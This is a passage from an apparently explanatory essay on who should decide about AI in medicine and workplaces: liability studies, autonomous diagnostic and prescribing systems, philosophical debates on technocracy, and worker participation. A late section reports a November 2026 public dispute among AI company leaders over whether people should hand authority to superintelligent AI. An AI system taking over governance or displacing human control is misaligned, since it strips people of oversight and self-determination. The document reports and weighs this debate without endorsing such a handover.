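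Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can bear the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

A doctor's signature is supposed to add a check on the decision, and it does so only if she can tell a good output from a bad one. She can check a lung scan by looking at the images, but with a risk score built from hundreds of variables, she may be able to judge only whether the system suits the patient. She might know, for example, that the patient is pregnant and that the developers never tested the system on pregnant women. A hospital could ask her to sign only for that narrower judgement and take responsibility for the score itself.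 A signature from a doctor who can't judge the output still gives the patient a named person to complain to, and it may make it easier to get compensation from an insurer, but a hospital could provide both by naming a responsible manager and insuring the system.

### How jurors assign blame

In the US, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused harm. If the case goes to trial, a jury usually decides, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

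Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 1,334 US adults a story in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and the patient suffered serious harm. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, and only the AI's part in the story changed.

| AI's part in the story | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
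|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were much less sympathetic to the radiologist when she had rejected a correct warning from the AI, and agreeing with the AI when it was wrong gave her little or no protection. They were more forgiving of a radiologist who had rejected the AI's finding if they were told how often it raised false alarms. Hospitals that record those rates could therefore help their doctors in court as well as when they read scans.

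In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI recommended either standard or unusual care. When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed the doctor less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not reduce blame in the same way.

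Participants in both experiments judged alone, without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. But if doctors believe that juries punish anyone who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong, they have a reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it, whatever real juries would do. Fear of a lawsuit would then leave them much less free to make the final decision, even if the hospital's rules still gave it to them.

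### Settling a disagreement

Some philosophers have proposed rules for when a doctor and an AI disagree. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, suggest using AI for routine second opinions. The doctor in charge goes ahead if the AI agrees with her, but has to consult another human doctor if it doesn't.

Asking a second radiologist only when the first disagrees with the AI adds little work. At the rates of agreement in the American clot study, about four scans in 100 would need one. The rule also prevents a doctor from dismissing a warning on her own, without forcing her to obey it. But it doesn't catch mistakes that the doctor and the AI share, and a doctor in a hurry could avoid the extra consultation by agreeing with the AI. Supporters of the accuracy argument would add that if the AI is more accurate than either doctor, the rule gives the final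 decision to a less reliable judge.

That objection treats AI as an epistemic authority, meaning a source so much more likely to be right than you are that you should adopt its view. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that AI systems can be such authorities. On an influential account by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, an authority's belief replaces your own reasons on the question rather than being weighed alongside them. A radiologist who thinks a shadow is harmless would then drop her opinion when a more reliable tool flags it. This approach has practical appeal because the radiologists in the Agarwal experiment combined the AI's evidence with their own so badly that seeing it didn't help them on average.

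Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or authorities?*, reply that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. They think that a person who has properly mastered a system can form an expert together with it, and that trust should go to this pair. Their reply is not a very convincing reason to ignore an accurate result, because doctors rightly rely every day on laboratory machines that understand nothing.

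A better objection is that the tool's record may not apply to a particular scan. Suppose the radiologist knows that the patient moved during the scan, and that movement produces shadows the tool often mistakes for clots. The tool's overall accuracy is then a poor guide to this scan, and she has good reason to trust her own judgment. Treating the tool as an authority makes sense only for cases like those on which it has proved accurate, and somebody has to decide which cases those are. If doctors decide freely, they can call every disagreement an exception. Hospitals could limit this by agreeing on the exceptions in advance, such as movement, metal implants or an unusual scanner, and by checking how often doctors are right when they claim any other.

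### Letting AI act without a doctor

The AMA issued two frameworks on clinical AI in October 2026. The first covers AI agents. Its central idea is that they must earn clinical authority through evidence, and it includes four questions to guide liability and licensing (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). The second sets out how different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

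The language of earned authority is notable because the organisation insists on the word "augmented". In August its chief executive, John Whyte, had answered the JAMA article by saying that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room, as Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports. A system that can earn authority might one day have enough to act alone, so the dispute with Emanuel and his co-authors becomes partly about evidence. The most useful study would randomly assign patients to AI alone or to a doctor working with the same AI, and follow their health.

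Money and law are further obstacles. According to epocrates' summary of the JAMA article, regulation and liability are based on having a supervising human, and there is no payment category for care without a clinician. That is broadly true, but eye screening is an exception. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In the trial behind the decision, with 900 people enrolled at primary-care sites, it detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those without. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has a billing code for this kind of test. Since 2019 the AMA's policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and carry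 insurance, and the maker of LumineticsCore does both.

The system can only refer a patient to an eye specialist or recommend another screening in a year, and the specialist decides on any treatment. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is more serious, but the next screening may catch it.

Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot that let the company Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its usual rules for the pilot, which covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and left out injections, painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could handle that class alone, and the system was to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that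 covered the AI.

Renewal is a sensible place to start, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and many patients go without medicine because a prescription has run out. But it still takes some medical judgment, because a patient's kidneys may have weakened since the last prescription, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts badly with the old one. A review of 250 cases is a weak test for rare dangers. If the AI made a serious mistake once in every 500 renewals, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that the doctors saw none in their 250. Even if they saw none, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as one in 84, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Utah's rule could catch a plainly bad system, but only continued checking after the doctors stepped back could establish that a system was safe.

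## The case for and against leaving decisions to experts

Someone in Utah had to decide how many renewals doctors should review before the AI could work alone, and someone in the hypothetical hospital has to decide how many false alarms the clot tool may raise. The simplest approach is to leave such decisions to the people who know most. Nobody thinks a hospital should put drug doses to a vote, and a believer in technocracy would apply the same reasoning to AI.

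The case for letting experts choose the clot tool's settings is roughly that some settings are better for patients than others, and a few people, such as chest radiologists and the data scientists who tested the tool, know the most about which ones. On this view, the hospital also owes patients the most competent decision it can get, because mistakes hurt patients who had no part in the decision. Another reason is that consulting everybody takes months, and a well-organised group, such as a department that wants fewer alerts, can take control of the process.

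### Whether there is a better answer

Experts can rule out some settings as worse than others. In the earlier illustration, the tool could catch 95 clots with 150 false alarms or 85 clots with 30. If a badly tuned version caught 80 with 60 false alarms, everyone should prefer the setting that catches 85 with 30, whatever they think of false alarms. But choosing between that setting and the one that catches 95 with 150 is a question of value, which experts can't answer with their expertise.

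In the 1960s, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways to combine expert knowledge with choices of this kind. His essay, *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, appeared in English in *Toward a Rational Society* (1970). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* places that book among his criticisms of the "authoritarian and technocratic structures" of universities and politics at the time.

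In the decisionist model, which Habermas traced to Weber, politicians choose the goals and experts supply the means. If a hospital used an AI tool to detect blood clots, an executive would tell the engineers that a missed clot is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and they would work out the alarm threshold. In the technocratic model, experts determine what the situation requires and politicians do little more than approve it. The engineers would pick the threshold with the best test score, and the executive would sign off. Habermas preferred the pragmatic model, in which experts and decision-makers keep talking and each side changes what the other is looking for. The engineers might run the tool for a month and report that most false alarms come at night. The night staff and some patients might then decide that false alarms matter more than they had thought, and ask for a different threshold.

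Habermas objected that the technocratic model treats questions about how to live as technical ones, while the decisionist model puts goals beyond reasoned discussion. The clot tool supports both objections. Aiming for the best test score already involves a judgement about which mistakes matter, and few executives could defend a ratio of 20 before seeing how it affects the ward. Habermas's own model is hard to put into practice because it needs people outside the expert group who have the time and information to take part. Someone who favours technocracy could also accept the decisionist model and let experts take over once someone else has set the ratio. That compromise would be reasonable if hospitals routinely recorded the ratio.

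### Who knows more, and who can tell

In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund uses "epistocracy" to mean rule by those who know best. He thinks its most plausible form is John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. Estlund grants that a better-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely, but argues that giving educated citizens more votes than the rest wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. His "demographic objection" is that educated citizens may share a flaw that cancels out the benefit of their education. For example, the people who seek education might be more racist than everyone else, even after receiving it.

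The objection also applies to a committee of radiologists and data scientists. Training makes each member better at judging a clot tool, but perhaps none of them has ever lost sleep over a false alarm, and all of them may work in departments that would share the credit for a successful launch. The committee could therefore consistently underestimate the harm of false alarms, even if each member knows more than the typical nurse or patient.

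Estlund also discusses Aristotle's argument against rule by a wise few. The best performer on a test would do better by working with the next best, so even the wisest person should usually decide with others. Estlund points out that the others could join the discussion without getting a vote. For example, a hospital could consult nurses and patients but let only the radiologists vote. The demographic objection makes that arrangement look less safe, because a group with a shared blind spot is likely to discount advice about what it can't see.

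Formal qualifications are also a poor guide to who the experts are. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that their fellow sociologists had shown why technical decisions should draw on more than certified experts, but had given no reason to limit who else should be included. They draw the line at specialist ability, whether it comes from a degree or from experience. One of their cases is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills. The farmers knew how their flocks grazed and how the land varied, and government scientists made mistakes by ignoring them. Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" for such knowledge. They count the farmers as experts without certificates, and stress that such people are found in small groups, not throughout the population.

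By this standard, a nurse who has worked nights on the chest ward for ten years is an expert on whether anyone will respond to an alert at three in the morning. Having once had a clot doesn't make a patient an expert on the tool's accuracy. Collins and Evans also recognise a kind of expertise that lets people talk usefully with specialists without being able to do their work. A manager who has spent years around engineers may have enough to ask them awkward questions.

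On this account, expertise entitles people to a say only in the technical part of a decision. *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, on Collins's website, describes the final decision as always political and rejects both populism and technocracy. The patient can therefore claim a say in weighing missed clots against false alarms because of what may happen to her, even if she has no expertise. Wynne objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted what the question was. If experts have already presented the choice about the clot tool as a question of accuracy, patients have lost the chance to ask whether the hospital should hire another radiologist instead.

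### From knowing better to being in charge

Even if everyone agreed on who the experts were, Estlund would deny that their knowledge alone gives them a right to decide. His objection to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published in Cato Unbound (2006), he called the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

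Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too. He argued that if giving orders because you know better is arrogant, giving them when you don't is more so. Estlund accepted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people as much as experts do. He said he had meant his question seriously and that some bosses have a satisfactory answer to it.

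Consent is one such answer. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, notes that most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs some other basis. Patients do consent to treatment, and a surgeon can justify operating by pointing to that consent. But a patient who agrees to a scan probably doesn't know that the clot tool has a threshold, and she hasn't agreed to it.

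The political philosopher Jason Brennan answered Estlund in 2011 by pointing to the harm that bad decisions do and arguing that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent ones. A defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence without claiming that law professors should try the case. On this view, incompetence disqualifies people from power even if expertise doesn't entitle anyone to it. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan called this reply the highlight of Brennan's article.

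Brennan's reply makes the best use of the point about harm, but it doesn't fully justify technocracy. It gives the hospital a reason to exclude people who can't interpret test results from the committee that judges those results, or to train them first. But radiologists have no proven competence at weighing the two kinds of mistake, so the reply doesn't justify excluding patients from that judgment.

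Estlund's position rests on the principle that people should not have to obey authority whose justification they could reasonably reject. Thomas Mulligan objects that this test would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. He has a point about hospitals, where the tool has to run at some threshold and somebody will have reasonable grounds to dislike whichever one is chosen.

Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* makes an objection to expert authority that doesn't depend on universal agreement. It argues that obeying an expert makes sense only if that is easier than working out the answer yourself. In a society with many outlooks, people either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains general authority over everybody. The objection does little to weaken radiologists' authority over scans, because exams and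 track records make good radiologists fairly easy to recognise. It is a bigger problem for a chief AI officer or an AI committee, whose authority may cover hiring, billing and diagnosis although nobody is an expert in all three.

Who decides can also change which options are available. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that less expert people may make a poorer choice from a better set of options and still do better overall. In an invented example, an expert committee might choose the best option it can get staff to follow, worth 7 out of 10. A mixed committee might miss its best option, worth 10, and choose one worth 8. It could have better options because nurses who helped write the rules for night alerts are more willing to follow them.

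### Speed and capture

Collins and Evans accept that wide participation risks "technological paralysis", though they add that relying on experts invites popular opposition. A radiologist with a patient in danger has no time to consult others. But a hospital may revise its AI tool's threshold only once a year, and it can easily spend a month on that. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let experts act within limits set by a slower process, but not to let them set those limits themselves.

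Capture is a risk whoever decides. A supplier that wants a favourable decision from an expert committee has to win over only a few members, and some of them may depend on it for data or research money. Most patients will never take part in an open consultation, so those who do may speak mainly for an organised group or from one bad experience. The risk of capture is a reason to check who is paying whom, but doesn't clearly favour experts.

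### What Weizenbaum would keep from computers

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. Better experts would not remove this objection. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists saw such programs as a future treatment.

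Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. Nobody knew how to make computers wise, so he thought nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. He especially opposed using them to replace people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love, or using them in ways that would have irreversible side effects nobody could fully foresee. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in a hostile review that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people.

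Progress has weakened the part of Weizenbaum's case that depends on what computers can't do. OpenAI's o1 model outscored doctors at choosing treatment in written cases. His point about respect doesn't depend on how well computers perform. A patient may want to hear that a treatment has failed from someone who will also die one day, even if a program would phrase it better. That supports letting patients insist on a human for some conversations, but it gives little reason to keep software from sorting scans. Weizenbaum also leaves little room for patients who would rather talk to a program.

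### Systems that decide well but cannot be followed

Weizenbaum also warned that organisations were relying on large programs that nobody understood any more. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher turns a similar worry into an argument about legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within the system, even if humans still approve every decision.

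Danaher is concerned that people can't understand the grounds for decisions that rely on algorithms, and sets aside the familiar complaint that these systems gather data in secret. He argues that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are excellent.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each arriving item to whatever shelf has room, so quite different products end up side by side. This wastes less space and gets goods out faster, but workers can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher admits that they can understand the system's purpose, though no person could keep track of all the items. The example is really about dependence, since anyone can understand a rule that puts goods where there is room, and readers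 in a library with closed shelves have always depended on a catalogue. The workers can no longer do the job without the system, which would give its owner power over them even if they understood it perfectly.

Another critic, in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity damages legitimacy only through the breaches of duties and rights that follow from it. Suppose a patient's scan waited six hours and she wants to know whether to complain. The hospital could tell her that the tool put the probability of a clot at 4 per cent, that the threshold was 5 per cent, and how often scans with that score turn out to show one. She could then challenge the threshold without following the software's calculation. Danaher wants people to know more than a system's general purpose, but he doesn't demand every detail, so this answer might largely satisfy him.

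Danaher claims that neither resisting these systems nor adapting to them is a full answer. Resistance is difficult because the systems are everywhere and often hard to notice. It also has moral drawbacks. Tax authorities that gave up their algorithms would catch fewer evaders. Officials who choose whom to investigate without software may discriminate without realising it, although software can copy the same bias. He then considers four ways to adapt.

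| Way to adapt | Danaher's objection | How it would work in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of the system's decisions | Reviewers may not understand the system, and if only specialists do, power passes to them | Radiologists can check a flagged scan, but not a risk score built from hundreds of variables |
| Drugs or implants that improve people's minds | Modest improvements would not make such complex systems understandable | The hospital has nothing of the kind to offer |
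| Devices with which ordinary people record those in power | Recordings supply data but no understanding | A patient could prove how long she waited but not why |
| A personal AI assistant | People would depend on its makers, lack the organisation's data and tend to defer to it | A chatbot can explain a diagnosis but has not seen the tool's local error rates |

Patients have since tried using chatbots as personal assistants, and the results partly support Danaher's view. The chatbots have helped some patients question a doctor's advice, but they also leave patients dependent on another company's software. Danaher suspects that the most workable answer combines a legal right to human review with some improvement in people's own abilities, but he is pessimistic about getting both in time.

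Danaher is right that none of these responses would be enough for a whole government. An individual organisation has an easier problem because it can choose differently for each decision. The hospital could refuse to use uncheckable systems when deciding who gets a transplant, but use one to predict how many beds it will need next week. The choice is harder when a system is far more accurate than the alternatives but impossible to check. The hospital then has to sacrifice either some patients' health or their ability to contest the decision, and Danaher's argument doesn't determine which matters more.

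### Technical staff, domain experts and the system itself

People who criticise technocracy often don't specify who is in charge. Engineers, radiologists or the software could have the final say over the clot tool, and the objections apply more strongly to some of these than to others.

| Objection | Technical staff decide | Domain experts decide | The system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge does not settle what to value | Strong, since they rarely see what either kind of mistake does to a patient | Weaker, since they see both, but patients bear the harm | Strong, since its goals come from whoever built or instructed it |
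| People can reasonably dispute who the expert is | Strong outside software and testing | Weak within their own field | Weak for cases like those in its tests, strong for others |
| Deciders share a bias or an interest | They want their product to succeed | They want to protect their jobs and standing | Every copy makes the same mistakes |
| Affected people cannot follow or contest the decision | Moderate, since someone can question them | Moderate, since a patient can ask for reasons | Strong if nobody can check the result |
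| The task calls for human wisdom or respect | Strong if they never meet the patient | Weak | Strong |

Domain experts are the best judges of how to use AI in their own field, which helps to explain why hospitals leave so many decisions to them. Their advantage disappears outside it. A radiologist, for example, has no special standing to decide how the hospital should use AI in hiring or whether it can afford an AI tool.

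The software also rarely runs without people directing it. Danaher considers the objection that a human elite of programmers and managers controls every such system. He answers that these people may not understand what they have built, and that if they do, the public is still ruled by experts instead of algorithms. An organisation that says "the system decides" should therefore be able to name the people who chose the system's goal. If the system is a general-purpose language model, some of those people work for the supplier.

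### Whether a company is like a state

Estlund, Habermas and Danaher wrote mainly about governments, which can fine and imprison people who never agreed to their rule. A company can't do that, so its managers could reasonably say they owe nobody a democratic justification for buying software.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson disputes this in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private when those who must obey have no standing to question how that power is used. Most American workplaces fit this description, because employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason and sometimes punish them for what they say or do outside work. AI can make the problem worse, because a call-centre worker who could argue with a supervisor about a low score may have nobody to argue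 with when software scores her calls.

In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if people bound by a state's rules are entitled to a vote on who makes them, workers are entitled to a vote in the firm for the same reason. Applied to AI, this would mean that staff or their elected representatives help decide whether to buy the software that scores them. Anderson, more cautiously, wants workers to have some kind of voice, alongside legal rights and the freedom to leave, but doesn't insist on full workplace democracy.

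Defenders of managers' authority often argue that the owners put up the money and so should decide how the company uses it. But owning a scanner only gives someone the right to decide who uses it. A radiologist has to obey her employer because she signed a contract, so the argument from ownership depends on how freely she signed it and how easily she can leave.

Anderson compares the argument that workers are free to leave to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Leaving a job is easier than leaving a country, though, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who responds to her in the same book, thinks she underrates how far competition for workers restrains employers. Who is right depends a good deal on the worker. A data scientist in a large city may have another job within a month, while a nurse in a town with one hospital may have to move house. If every hospital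 buys the same scheduling software, nurses will still have to use it after changing employers.

The argument from efficiency is stronger. Anderson accepts that firms need somebody who can give instructions without a debate. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that firms owned by their workers do best when those workers have similar interests, as partners in a law firm do, because disagreement is expensive. Worker ownership would suit a hospital much less well, because it employs surgeons, cleaners, nurses and engineers. But this is mainly an argument against voting on everything, and it is weaker against giving workers some votes on the general rules. Large German companies, for example, have had workers' representatives on their supervisory boards for decades.

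The comparison with the state is therefore strongest for people who can't easily leave and for decisions that affect their basic interests. Patients often meet both conditions, particularly when they arrive by ambulance, yet workplace democracy would give them no say. A hospital run entirely by its staff could be as technocratic as ever for everyone else. For example, radiologists and nurses could vote for a threshold that makes their shifts quieter but misses more clots.

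### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about leaving decisions to AI on a much larger scale, once it becomes superintelligent, meaning that it far surpasses human abilities. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. The reasoning she described resembles the argument from accuracy in medicine: if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge.

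Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety were at stake. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

His rivals had been publicly supporting human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." In October his colleague Dean Ball had told a Harvard audience that the industry had quietly accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent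 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He urged his listeners to reject that view. When he published the lecture, he stressed that he spoke only for himself (Ball, *The Silent Consensus*, 2026).

Amodei replied on the day of Mills's report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused other chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different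 in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that Amodei's denial was inconsistent with his own writing and with more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

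The stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. Both companies also sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but tasks often include small governing decisions. Sorting a queue of scans, for example, determines which patients wait. An AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish has to decide which side effects are worth accepting, unless somebody has told it, and neither Amodei's distinction nor his rivals' slogans establish who that should be.

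## How workers and affected people gain a say

Most people who work with an AI system, or whose treatment or job prospects depend on it, had no part in choosing it. Laws, contracts and voluntary schemes can give them a say, but some only let people hear about a decision, while others let them stop it. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein classed informing and consulting people as tokenism when an authority goes no further, because neither guarantees that anyone will act on what people say. Democratic input here means that workers, patients or the public can change a decision, and holding a meeting does not by itself give them that power.

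| Form | Who usually takes part | When | If management disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Workers and their representatives, sometimes applicants or patients | Shortly before use begins | It goes ahead |
| Being consulted | Staff representatives, patient panels, citizens' juries | During planning, at best | It listens and goes ahead |
| Helping to design | A few users or affected people | While the builders can still change the system | It can drop the design |
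| Bargaining | Unions | When a contract comes up for renewal | The union can strike or accept less |
| Holding a veto | Elected staff representatives, on subjects listed in law | Before use begins | It cannot lawfully start |

### The duty to inform workers

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using AI that the law classes as high-risk. This includes software for screening job applicants and monitoring staff. Employers will have to disclose only that the workers will be subject to the system, and the Act gives workers who object no right to stop it.

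This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and staff monitoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If a company installs software in November 2027 to score its call-centre staff and never significantly changes the design, it may never have to tell them under this law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

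artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that existing national and EU rules on informing and consulting workers still apply in the meantime. Some of these rules require much more than the Act does.

Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, a decision about them. This will help job applicants, but the rule covers only the uses listed in Annex III. If the clot tool counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, the rule would not require a European hospital to tell patients about it. But Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients, so lawyers could argue about whether moving a scan up the queue qualifies.

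### Consulting people and designing with them

A citizens' jury is one of the more thorough ways to consult the public. The organisers recruit a small group that roughly resembles the population, let its members question experts for several days, and ask for a verdict. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between three imaginary AI systems, the most accurate of which could not explain its decisions. They did this for two medical tasks, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, and two non-medical ones, hiring and dealing with offenders.

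The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for the medical tasks, but for hiring and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment. Danaher's worry about systems that nobody can follow may therefore matter less to patients than to philosophers, at least when the alternative is a less accurate diagnosis.

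The UK's data-protection regulator drew on the juries when it wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions, so the jurors had some influence on policy. But no hospital had to follow their verdict. The organisers had also fixed the three options, so jurors could not choose to spend the money on more doctors instead.

People can have more influence if they help to build the system. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that hand it out. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each compared pairs of possible recipients. The researchers used these comparisons to train a model of each person's priorities, then used a vote among the models to work out where each new donation should go. They found that this made the distribution of food fairer, and that building the models exposed inconsistencies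 in the staff's decisions.

This method brings into the open value judgments that an engineer might otherwise make alone. It suits the charity because the same kind of choice comes up many times a day and ordinary people can understand it. But the charity still had the right to decide whether to use the result, and someone had to decide how much each group's vote should count.

Participants' satisfaction is a poor measure of their power. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. These people were much more willing to use the algorithm than those who could not adjust the forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only tiny adjustments. A hospital could probably please its radiologists by letting them move the clot tool's threshold within a range too narrow to affect any patient. A better measure is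 how much the plan changed after participants had their say.

### What the screenwriters won

Unions can put pressure on an employer that a consultation can't, because their members can stop work. AI was one of the main issues in the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers. The strike began on 2 May, and the union reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*.

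WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* states that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". This rule mostly affects pay and credit. A studio can still generate a screenplay with AI, but WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that it can't hand that screenplay to a writer and pay only the fee for a rewrite. The studio has to treat the writer as the screenplay's first writer, so it saves much less money by using AI.

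| Clause | What the writer or guild gains | What the studio can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is not source material (2023) | An AI draft can't reduce a writer's credit or related rights | Generate the draft |
| No writer has to use AI (2023) | The right to refuse a tool such as ChatGPT | Stop a writer from using one |
| Studios must disclose AI material (2023) | Writers know what they are working on | Give them the material |
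| Studios must report certain training licences (2026) | The guild can ask to discuss the licence and payment | Grant the licence |

The second clause is the closest to a veto. A writer may use AI only with the company's consent, and the company can't require the writer to use it, so either side can keep AI out of the writer's own work. Few professionals have this right. For example, a radiologist whose hospital buys the clot tool will usually see its alerts whether she wants them or not.

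The next round of bargaining added little to the 2023 protections. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached a surprise four-year deal in April after roughly three weeks of talks. According to the WGA's summary, the new contract keeps all the 2023 protections and requires companies to give the guild written notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then request a discussion, including about payment for writers, but it can't block the licence, and the companies don't have to agree to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* judged that this would make licensing only slightly more onerous.

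The guild's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, for which it secured at least $321 million in projected additional contributions. A union negotiates AI terms alongside health insurance and pay, so it has to weigh them against each other. Outsiders can't tell how much more control over AI the guild could have won if its health fund had been in better financial shape. The contract also runs until May 2030, and the studios' tools will probably change far more than its terms before then.

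### Nurses and software that scores patients

Nurses have different concerns, because the software in dispute often affects how many of them work on a ward. Some hospitals use it to estimate how ill each patient is and assign staff accordingly. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, more than two-thirds of the nurses whose employers used such scores said the scores differed from their own assessments. The respondents had a stake in higher staffing, and the survey couldn't show whether the nurses or the scores were right. But a nurse who thinks a score is too low has a good reason to want more than the right to complain, since she will be caring for the patient with too little help.

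Nurses' unions have demanded advance notice of AI systems, a say in choosing them, and protection for nurses who override them. About 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike in January 2026 over demands that included limits on AI. Their union announced that the contracts that ended the strike contained AI safeguards.

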